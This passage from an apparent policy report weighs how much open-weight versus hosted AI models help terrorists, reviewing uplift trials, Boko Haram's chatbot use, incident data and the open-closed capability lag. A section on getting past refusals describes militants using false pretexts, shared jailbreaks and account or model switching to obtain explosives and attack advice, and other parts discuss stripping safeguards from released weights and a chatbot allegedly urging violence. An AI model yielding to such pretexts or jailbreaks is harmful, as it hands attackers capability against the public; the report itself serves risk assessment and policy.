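Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the source of the refusal figures in the previous section, also compared models' answers with web search results. Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel that AI agents ran searches equivalent to each request and collected what a competent person could find in public sources in a comparable time. Testers then graded the difference between those results and the models' answers.

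In this comparison, about a third of the answers were more useful than search results. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on explosives or on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave answers that the testers considered accurate and detailed enough to act on. Of the 27 models, four were closed and two had been stripped of their safeguards, so at least nine of the fifteen were open-weight models with their safeguards intact.

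These results cover only the first baseline in the formula, so they don't show how much more a stripped model offers than a hosted one. The count of fifteen also depends on how many questions the testers asked, since one answer was enough.

The AI agent that runs the search may keep searching longer than a frightened teenager would, in which case the test understates what a model adds for him. It may also miss books, videos and private channels that a committed extremist would know about, and the test would then overstate what a model adds for that person.

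A more basic problem with grading text is that a grader can judge whether an answer is correct and complete, but only a test with people can show whether a reader would understand it, obtain what it requires, or notice a mistake.

### Trials with people

OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, ran the first such trials in 2024. OpenAI's had 100 participants and RAND's had fewer. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), neither trial found that the models of the time gave people planning biological attacks a statistically significant advantage.

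*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect on work done at a computer. The researchers gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading hosted models. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The researchers report this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, and people using them still got most answers wrong.

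One result from the same trial supports the sceptics. For a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The group with models scored 53% and the group without them 58%, not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' usual advantage came partly from finding the right source. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

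In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory results. The study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

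Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%). In one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, a rare direct measurement of time saved.

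So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have failed to detect even a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the group that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that a text-based search comparison leaves out something important.

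In the largest trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for a fictional attacker using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some used an unreleased Amazon model and others an ordinary search engine. Experts marked the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the radiological plans met that test.

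The trial also shows why grading a model's text can mislead. Experts judged 69% of the sampled conversations about chemical weapons to be expert-level instruction, yet the model did not materially improve the chemical plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the radiological result rests on experts' estimates of what would have happened.

Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in a follow-up test the radiological uplift fell below the threshold. These changes would be less effective on a released model, because someone with the weights could try to undo them.

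Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Kimi K3, an older released model, as the baseline for Beam. Before publishing Beam's weights, Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten with Beam and ten with K3. The median score was zero in both groups. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for K3, but one K3 user scored 56, which was most of that group's total.

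Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to settle that, and it had no group using only the internet. The median is also a poor measure of risk when one capable person could do great harm, and the user who scored 56 may be more informative than the eight K3 users who scored zero. Beam's low score may partly reflect refusals, which someone could remove after release. In a separate test, it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the twelve other open models refused 35.9% or fewer.

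Results can also go out of date within months. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe the uplift in RAND's human study as statistically insignificant. But they found that the AI agents of April 2026 had put offensive hacking within reach of far more people, including those without special expertise. An agent does the work itself, so its user needs less skill than someone following a chatbot's advice.

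| Trial | Task | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 57 | Internet only | About 17% correct, against 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory tasks | 153 | Internet only | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans | 527 | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
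| Reflection AI | Written plan for one virus | 20 | Another open-weight model | Median of zero for both |

The studies that compared models with the internet all used hosted models. Their results suggest how much a model of equal ability, stripped of its safeguards, might add to a web search, but not how much of that a determined user could already get from a hosted model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people given models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. If extremists found it equally easy, a stripped model would add little to a hosted one. But the participants were working through set problems, many of them about routine laboratory work, so their requests may not have resembled a terrorist's. The three companies whose models they used also strengthened their protections against biological misuse in 2025.

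### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars to spend on computing, which is well beyond the means of most extremists.

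The altered copy almost never refused a request, but overall it scored below o3, the hosted OpenAI model used for comparison. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside biology tests, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open R1 model with web access.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered copy did not reach the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

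Wallace and colleagues point out that they didn't give the other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do and may have overstated what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is biased the other way, because they used a version without refusals to represent the most that a user could get by jailbreaking it. An ordinary user would get less from o3, so the altered gpt-oss might add more for them than the scores suggest.

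By November 2026, many more open models were available. Reflection AI ran 13 of them, including Beam, on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. The reference score for human experts was 31%. A developer releasing another model of similar ability can truthfully say that it adds little to what is already public.

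### Propaganda

If, as sceptics say, propagandists are short of readers rather than text, being able to produce more text adds little. It may still help a group that has to replace posts as fast as platforms remove them, or that wants to vary its wording to get past filters. The group can get much of this help from a hosted model, though the provider may notice hundreds of similar requests.

Translating text is more useful than producing more of it, because a translation can reach people who couldn't read the original. A movement with one gifted writer and no translators gains an ability it lacked. But hosted models translate well, and many older released models are good enough for slogans and short articles. A new release therefore helps mainly with long or openly violent texts that hosted models refuse, or with languages that older models handle badly.

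A chatbot that argues for an extremist cause is harder to compare with existing material, because unlike a leaflet it can answer a reader's doubts at any hour and adapt its argument to the person. Extremists have been able to make crude versions on hosted services since at least 2023, so the main advantage of released weights is that the AI company can't withdraw the model. The trials above tested biology, hacking and attack plans, and none measured whether such a chatbot recruits anyone.

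### Conventional attacks

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues in Breaking Defense that easier access to public information would make conventional attacks deadlier. He compares the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing, for which he gives a toll of five, and attributes much of the difference to better information. But the Boston bombers also had published instructions, from an al-Qaeda magazine, and the Oklahoma City bombers had military training as well as published manuals. This suggests that skill and preparation mattered at least as much as information.

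Brobst's other example makes a better case for synthesis, which means finding scattered information and making it usable. He imagines militants in Africa who capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate. An AI model finds the Russian manual and an English video, and translates both into their language, Bambara. Everything they need was already public, but they couldn't have understood it. A hosted model might well do this too, since a request to translate a manual looks ordinary. Brobst wants providers to tighten their safeguards on such requests, which would make a stripped model more valuable to the militants.

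Correcting errors may matter more than synthesis. Klempner writes that nearly half of lone attackers already consult bomb-making manuals, but they can't learn from a manual why something has failed. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. The share of answers that corrected major errors was 37 percentage points higher among people with models, although the plausible range was very wide, from about 6 to 67. But only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help.

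A model's corrections can also be wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first supply requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right supplies. Zhang and colleagues found that when participants with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. An attacker who trusts a bad answer may lose time or injure himself.

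Under Klempner's rule, half of would-be attackers give up whenever the effort doubles, so the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort required. A model that cut the effort by a quarter would increase that number by a third, so even modest help might matter. The rule is a rough generalisation, and nobody has measured how much effort a model saves a real plotter.

Encouragement differs from technical help because it affects a person's will more than his ability. Hadley thinks a model that withholds technical instructions can still overcome a person's hesitation or sharpen his reasons for choosing a target, and expects small nudges to add up over a long exchange. The people most likely to be affected may be socially isolated. Klempner cites a study of people involved in lone-actor plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012, which found that 52.9% were socially isolated.

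A comparison with web searches alone would overstate how much encouragement a model adds. Search engines offer none, but many extremists already find it in online groups, where Hadley says much youth radicalisation takes place. Some hosted chatbots have also encouraged violence in tests. The stripped model's advantage is that it is always available and won't report or ban the user. Its advantage over an online group is greatest for someone who has no group or is afraid to join one. Researchers would struggle to test this with volunteers, since a realistic trial would have to encourage real people towards violence.

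### Mass-casualty weapons

For biological weapons, models have helped novices most with the computer work, but a new release now adds least there because an extremist could already get that kind of help from a public model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with models scored 78% on one DNA design task, while those without scored 17%. Reflection AI reported that by late 2026, 11 of the 13 open models it tested could solve each of its ten problems of the same kind at least once in three attempts, without a person's help.

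The physical work is much harder to teach in text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, observes that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for people untrained in biology. Klempner cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult had money and motivation but often failed, because written procedures leave out much of what an experienced worker knows.

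Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from. Most still failed at the core tasks after eight weeks, with or without a model. An extremist would also have to obtain the materials and equipment without attracting attention, which the trial did not test. A model can suggest suppliers but can't provide the materials or equipment. The trial is weaker evidence about more recent models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, though nobody has shown that help with laboratory work improves at that rate.

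*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed a model's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but nearly all of their participants had very little experience. Few extremists have university training in biology, but for one who does, a hosted model with strict biology safeguards may be little use, and the best model with its safeguards removed may be the alternative that matters.

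## What extremists have been found using

The fullest account of how a terrorist organisation uses AI is Antonia Juelich's *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published on 10 July 2026. Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in northeast Nigeria. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, which people normally use as hosted chatbots.

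### How Boko Haram used chatbots

Boko Haram has two rival factions, and both used AI. Islamic State operatives began training the allied faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, in about 2023. They taught selected commanders in person and online, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the trainers also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. The other faction got its training through different jihadist contacts.

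Each faction then set up AI teams of five to 20 members. The teams questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions to a commander or an AI team and received the answers from them.

In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast from the website Lawfare, Juelich gives an example of how chatbots saved the group time. When fighters seized a weapon they didn't recognise, the group used to ask its contacts abroad and wait for a reply or for a trainer to visit. With a chatbot, commanders could identify the weapon and learn how to maintain it the same day.

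The groups also used AI to plan attacks, avoid surveillance, organise supplies and make their explosives more powerful. They used it to work out how to get motorcycles across the trenches around army bases, and to review what had gone wrong after attacks. One former fighter said his group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on one attack, and had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

Of the uses in these accounts, armed drones come closest to a new ability. Islamic State West Africa Province had long experimented with them, searched the internet and received foreign help. Former members said specific answers from AI finally made the drones work. Because the group also had these other sources of help, nobody can tell how much AI sped this up.

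The chatbots also gave wrong answers. Some members died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, although Juelich couldn't establish whether the instructions were wrong or the men had carried them out badly. The former members thought they were limited mainly by a shortage of people who knew how to use AI well.

Juelich told the news agency AFP that terrorists had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", in an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Islamic State was training commanders in Nigeria roughly a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the slow adoption that sceptics described in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in *CTC Sentinel* two months before her study. It is also much faster than al-Qaeda's adoption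 of social media, which Fishman says lagged by three years.

The disagreement comes partly from where people looked. The earlier evidence of hesitation came from online posts by jihadists and their supporters. Juelich thinks armed groups have reasons to hide their use of AI that their online supporters don't share.

Evidence from one movement is a narrow basis for conclusions about terrorists in general. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher at American University, says in the same podcast that al-Shabaab in Somalia seems to be behind Boko Haram in using AI. American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet, and it is already learning to use drones. She expects AI to make established groups perhaps 10 or 20% better at what they do.

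### How they got past refusals

The chatbots sometimes refused requests about explosives, weapons or attacks. Trained members gave false reasons for asking, used jailbreaks they had learned from others, and turned to outside trainers when these failed. They also switched to another account if a provider blocked one, and to a competitor's model if one company's refused. One commander described the restrictions as manageable.

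Each faction had one trained team that got around the refusals, so commanders who knew nothing about jailbreaks could get answers. People who post stripped models also do this work for others, but a team using a hosted model has to keep doing it because the provider can close its account or block a jailbreak. Nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the factions.

AI companies responded that their safeguards had improved since the period Juelich studied. Most of the use her interviewees described took place in 2024, and she didn't test whether the same methods would still work. She accepts that some companies have made progress, but *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in which US government investigators got viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

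### Whether anyone described a downloaded model

HSToday and ASIS International both describe the study in detail, but neither mentions a former member who downloaded or altered a model. Juelich doesn't mention one in the podcast either. Her interviewees talked about subscriptions, refusals and blocked accounts, which are features of hosted services.

That doesn't show that nobody in Boko Haram ran a model privately. Meta and DeepSeek both publish weights, so a man who remembers "DeepSeek" could in principle have used a downloaded copy. Fighters who passed their questions to their superiors wouldn't have known where the model was running.

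If the group did use only hosted models, it had practical reasons. The laptops could have run only small models, which in 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than the leading chatbots. Its members could also get past the hosted models' refusals. A local model with its safeguards removed would have offered them privacy and fewer refusals to work around, but worse answers.

In the podcast, Juelich calls for minimum safety standards across providers and warns that even the strongest safeguards give little practical security if people can freely get highly capable open-weight models. She is describing how extremists could escape stricter hosted services, which her interviewees had not needed to do.

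### The limits of testimony

Juelich dates her interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The men described events from 2023 to mid-2025, so some were recalling things from two or more years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, probably through confusion with the period they covered. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) agrees with Juelich's dates.

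Dexter Ingram, who used to lead the US State Department's work against violent extremism, describes the evidence in *The Handler Was the App* as "field testimony, not server logs". He adds that nobody has shown that the fighters became measurably more lethal. Former members might exaggerate what their group could do, play down their own part in it, or credit a chatbot with an improvement that came from practice or a foreign trainer. They may also differ from members who stayed.

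The study has some strengths. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), an article shared by Maryland's state intelligence centre. She spoke to most of the men more than once or at length, averaging about two interviews each, and members of rival factions gave similar accounts. The men's testimony is most reliable on matters many of them would have seen, such as the names of the chatbots and the existence of the teams, and least reliable on how much AI improved a bomb. Juelich doesn't claim to have measured that improvement, or that AI enabled any attack that couldn't have happened without it.

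### The incident tracker

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 cases worldwide in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, Hadley writes. These cases involved at least 11 tools and had links to more than 70 deaths.

A little over 70 people died in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI, but some of those perpetrators might have killed as many people without it. That averages about two deaths per case across more than 30 cases, though some of the cases were plots that killed nobody.

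Some of the tracker's cases may not involve extremism, since Ingram says it covers "terrorism or mass violence". He also describes a man who waited, armed, for a truck near Miami's airport in September 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini had sent him to destroy the truck and kill any witnesses. Google says Gemini repeatedly referred him to a crisis line, and the court has not ruled. The man had no group or ideology. Ingram doesn't say whether the tracker includes him, but its scope could cover people like him.

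Neither Hadley nor Ingram lists the cases or divides them into hosted and downloaded models. The number of tools doesn't show whether any were downloaded, since all 11 could easily be hosted chatbots. Former Boko Haram members alone named six.

Other sources identify some of the models. The suspects used ChatGPT in Vienna and, investigators reportedly allege, in Delhi. Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal, found that documented terrorist plots involving commercially available AI rose significantly in 2025. The plotters used it for research and planning, to visualise scenarios, and for step-by-step guidance. Commercial tools are usually hosted, so the documented plots mostly involve hosted access.

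### Signs of downloaded models

In January 2026 the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremist groups, drew attention to a chat among Islamic State supporters on the platform RocketChat. A user there had allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives and other means of destruction, according to the project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026).

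The Islamic State supporter may have downloaded a stripped model, but he could also have rented one, or jailbroken an ordinary chatbot and called it "uncensored". He may also have invented the conversation to impress the others. The case is evidence that he wanted an uncensored model, or wanted people to think he had one, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

Broekaert and Clarke describe a user who praised the code his locally run model produced. His case is clearer because he said where the model ran, but he was only describing his own experiment. They also found advice to use local models. That advice and analysts' unconfirmed suspicion about al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel are even weaker evidence.

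At first, the far right used both downloaded weights and hosted services. In 2023, 4chan users made antisemitic characters with leaked LLaMA weights and on Character.AI. In early 2024 Gab, an American social network with a large far-right following, launched its own chatbots, including one that answered as Adolf Hitler. This was also hosted access, but the host was sympathetic and had itself set the views its chatbots expressed.

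A chatbot hosted by a sympathizer removes most of the obstacles on both routes. Users don't have to install a model or get around its refusals, and the operator doesn't want to ban them for their views. But the operator still has to get a model, and a published one is an obvious choice because no supplier can cut it off. Unlike the chatbots Boko Haram used, this kind is meant to spread an ideology and doesn't have to be accurate.

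The table sorts the cases that these sources describe in enough detail.

| Users | Model | Where it ran | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram, 2023–2025 | Six leading chatbots | Hosted | Attacks, according to former members |
| Delhi suspect, 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted | An attack; investigators reportedly allege the link |
| Vienna suspect, 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted | Questions in his logs; no imminent plot |
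| 4chan users, 2023 | LLaMA and Character.AI | Both | Experiments with hateful characters |
| Gab, 2024 | Its own chatbots | Hosted by Gab | A public service promoting far-right views |
| Islamic State supporter (Broekaert and Clarke) | Unnamed local model | Downloaded | His claim to have produced code |
| Islamic State supporter (Counter Extremism Project) | "Uncensored AI" | Unknown | An alleged conversation about explosives |
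| Al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel | Open-source models | Unknown | Analysts' suspicion |

All the attacks in the table involve hosted models, while the evidence on downloaded language models consists of claims, experiments and suspicion. In War on the Rocks, Fishman expects local models to be "catnip for violent non-state actors", and CSIS expects terrorists to rely on both commercial models and open-source tools, but neither prediction is evidence of use.

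### Why private use is harder to see

A case becomes public only if someone discovers the plot or attack, investigators learn that the person used AI, and someone publishes that fact. Hosted access makes the first two more likely, because a provider may notice the conversations and ban the account or call the police. After an arrest, investigators can ask the provider for its logs as well as search the suspect's devices.

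Someone who runs a model on his own computer creates no records at a company. If he loses his nerve and abandons his plot, nobody may ever learn of it. If police arrest him, they might overlook the model or have no reason to mention it in court. A count of known cases therefore understates local use more than hosted use.

Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect what people did months or years before and include only cases that led to a charge. This affects the evidence on both hosted and downloaded models, but it matters more for downloaded ones, because the tool that automated stripping them appeared in November 2025, after most of the documented cases. Someone who started using a stripped model in spring 2026 might not reach a court until 2027.

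### How much the bias can explain

The size of the bias matters. Suppose that 3 of 30 known cases involved a privately run model and 27 a hosted one. These figures are invented, since nobody has published the real split. The true share of private use depends on how much likelier hosted use is to come to light:

actual private share = (3 × *k*) / (3 × *k* + 27)

Here *k* is the number of times likelier that a hosted case becomes known than a private one.

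| Hosted use is likelier to come to light by a factor of | Actual share of private use |
|---:|---:|
| 1 (no bias) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |

A modest bias toward discovering hosted use would hide a sizeable minority of private users. But private use would be as common as hosted use only if hosted cases were nine times as likely as private ones to become known.

Whether a factor of nine is realistic depends on how cases come to light. If a provider's report starts the investigation, the bias is total, because no provider can report someone who runs a model privately. The bias should be much smaller after a completed attack, when police usually search the attacker's home and computer regardless of which kind of model he used. A downloaded model is a file of several gigabytes, and the software that runs it often saves past conversations. An attacker can delete both, but many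 don't expect to be searched or don't care.

Completed attacks are therefore a better guide than foiled plots to what extremists use. Tech Against Terrorism could test for this bias by publishing which model the person used in each case and what started the investigation. If hosted models were as dominant in cases that began with an attack as in cases that began with a provider's report, missing records would explain little of the gap in recorded use between hosted and released models.

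The Boko Haram study provides a partial test because it didn't depend on provider logs or police files. Juelich asked people what they had used, and they could have described a downloaded model as easily as ChatGPT. The members whose accounts have been published still talked about hosted services. Record-keeping can't explain that, although the members' incomplete knowledge might explain some of it. The group also had good reason to hide, and its trainers responded by supplying encrypted laptops for use with hosted chatbots.

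According to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), people who make sexual abuse images of children favour open models because they can work offline, with little chance that anyone will moderate them. Researchers know about this preference even though the offenders work privately. The comparison is rough, but if terrorists relied on local models to the same degree, more signs of it should probably have turned up by now.

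The comparison is imperfect, partly because abuse images are themselves illegal, so police look for them and prosecutors describe how the offender made them. A plotter's private conversation leaves no such product. People who make abuse images also have a stronger motive to avoid hosted services, which are much less likely to produce these images than to give general advice about an attack. If that motive drives people to private models, extremists would move to them too once hosted chatbots reliably refused their requests.

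Al-Shabaab would be a natural early user of a model that runs offline, since it already limits its phones and internet connections for fear of air strikes. Bacon reports no sign that the group uses one, but she also says she doesn't know everything it does.

The bias probably hides some private users, especially individuals who were never caught. But it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern up to 2025, because the one large body of evidence that doesn't depend on records also points to hosted chatbots. The known cases are a much weaker guide to 2026, because stripped models have become better and easier to get, and the investigations that might reveal their use have hardly begun.

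### What the Belfer Center predicts

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem", co-written by Juelich, on how a first major terrorist attack using AI might happen. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

Another of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the model behind a major attack of this kind to be either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He counts an event as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

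Casper's prediction doesn't favour released weights over hosted access, because it rules out only attacks planned with closed models that have good safeguards. Judging by the 2026 test results, many hosted services lack good safeguards, so an attack planned with one of them would also fit the prediction.

The paper's nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they don't cover Boko Haram's bombs and raids. Past cases are a weak guide to the attacks they do cover. Former Boko Haram members found refusals from hosted models manageable when they asked about conventional weapons, but the leading providers guard biological questions more closely. Some of the men told Juelich that the group's leaders had discussed biological weapons and considered them out of reach. A group that tried to build one would have more reason than Boko Haram has had so far to look for a capable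 model that doesn't refuse.

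## How far released models trail hosted ones, and whether alteration can be slowed

The capability lag is the time the best released models take to match the best hosted ones. It determines how long an extremist must wait for a new ability to appear in a model they can alter. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and seven months.

### How long the lag is

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading hosted models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading hosted model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

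Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the gap on a single day, 3 December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models that day with a score that a hosted Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag in hacking seems to be longer. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between hosted models from March (157) and April (162), so it was six to seven months behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The newest hosted models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

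In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed hosted ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In December it reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a hosted model Anthropic released in June. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag on this test was about five months, and the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held.

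Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts released models about 4.4 months behind hosted ones. It compares them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | General | under 12 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
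| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long hacking tasks | about 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because its scores have a margin of error, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a hosted one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

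The measured lag also depends on the day chosen, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. If developers published a new leader every four months, and each was two months behind on its first day, the lag would range from two to six months and average four. A lag measured on release day will therefore usually be lower than the average over time.

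A released model can trail hosted ones by different amounts on different tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The institute couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Mozilla found little difference between open and closed models on tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Most of the tasks extremists have given chatbots, such as translating text and answering technical questions, are shorter than that.

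All of these comparisons use hosted models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Released models therefore probably trail the best existing model by longer, but the longer lag makes no difference to an extremist unless somebody steals that model.

### What the lag does to the comparison

For an ability that appears first in a hosted model, released weights are the faster route only if:

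time to get past the hosted safeguards > lag + time to strip the released model + time to set it up

If the lag is 93 days and the other two steps take a week, the hosted model's safeguards would have to hold an extremist back for 100 days before the released model became the faster route. Stripping the released model's safeguards in one day instead of seven hardly changes that total.

Someone jailbroke Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 within two days of its launch on 9 June 2026. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3 was still below Fable 5's level when its weights came out in late July. K3.1 Pro had passed that level when its weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's launch. But Fable 5 was offline by 12 June, and it returned with a filter against a reported jailbreak. Jailbreaking the hosted model therefore gave access to that level of capability months earlier, but the access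 may have lasted only days, while anyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro can keep it.

In early December, K3.1 Pro could match the general score of any hosted model available before September. An extremist who starts today and wants only what hosted models could already do last spring doesn't have to wait for released models to catch up. For him, the comparison between released and hosted models depends on safeguards, hardware and the quality of the answers.

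The leading open-weight models are far too large to run on a home computer, so a user who wants to keep his questions private has to wait longer, until a smaller model reaches the same level. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 matched the leading models of up to a year earlier. If that still holds, a user in December 2026 can privately run a model roughly as capable as the best hosted models at the end of 2025.

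A model that trails the best hosted models by six months can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was that far behind at the time, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet sent them to users, so the model could study each fix to find the flaw it repaired.

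Released models' lower prices may make up for some of their lag. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only if the model has some chance of completing the task.

### Kimi K3

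Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

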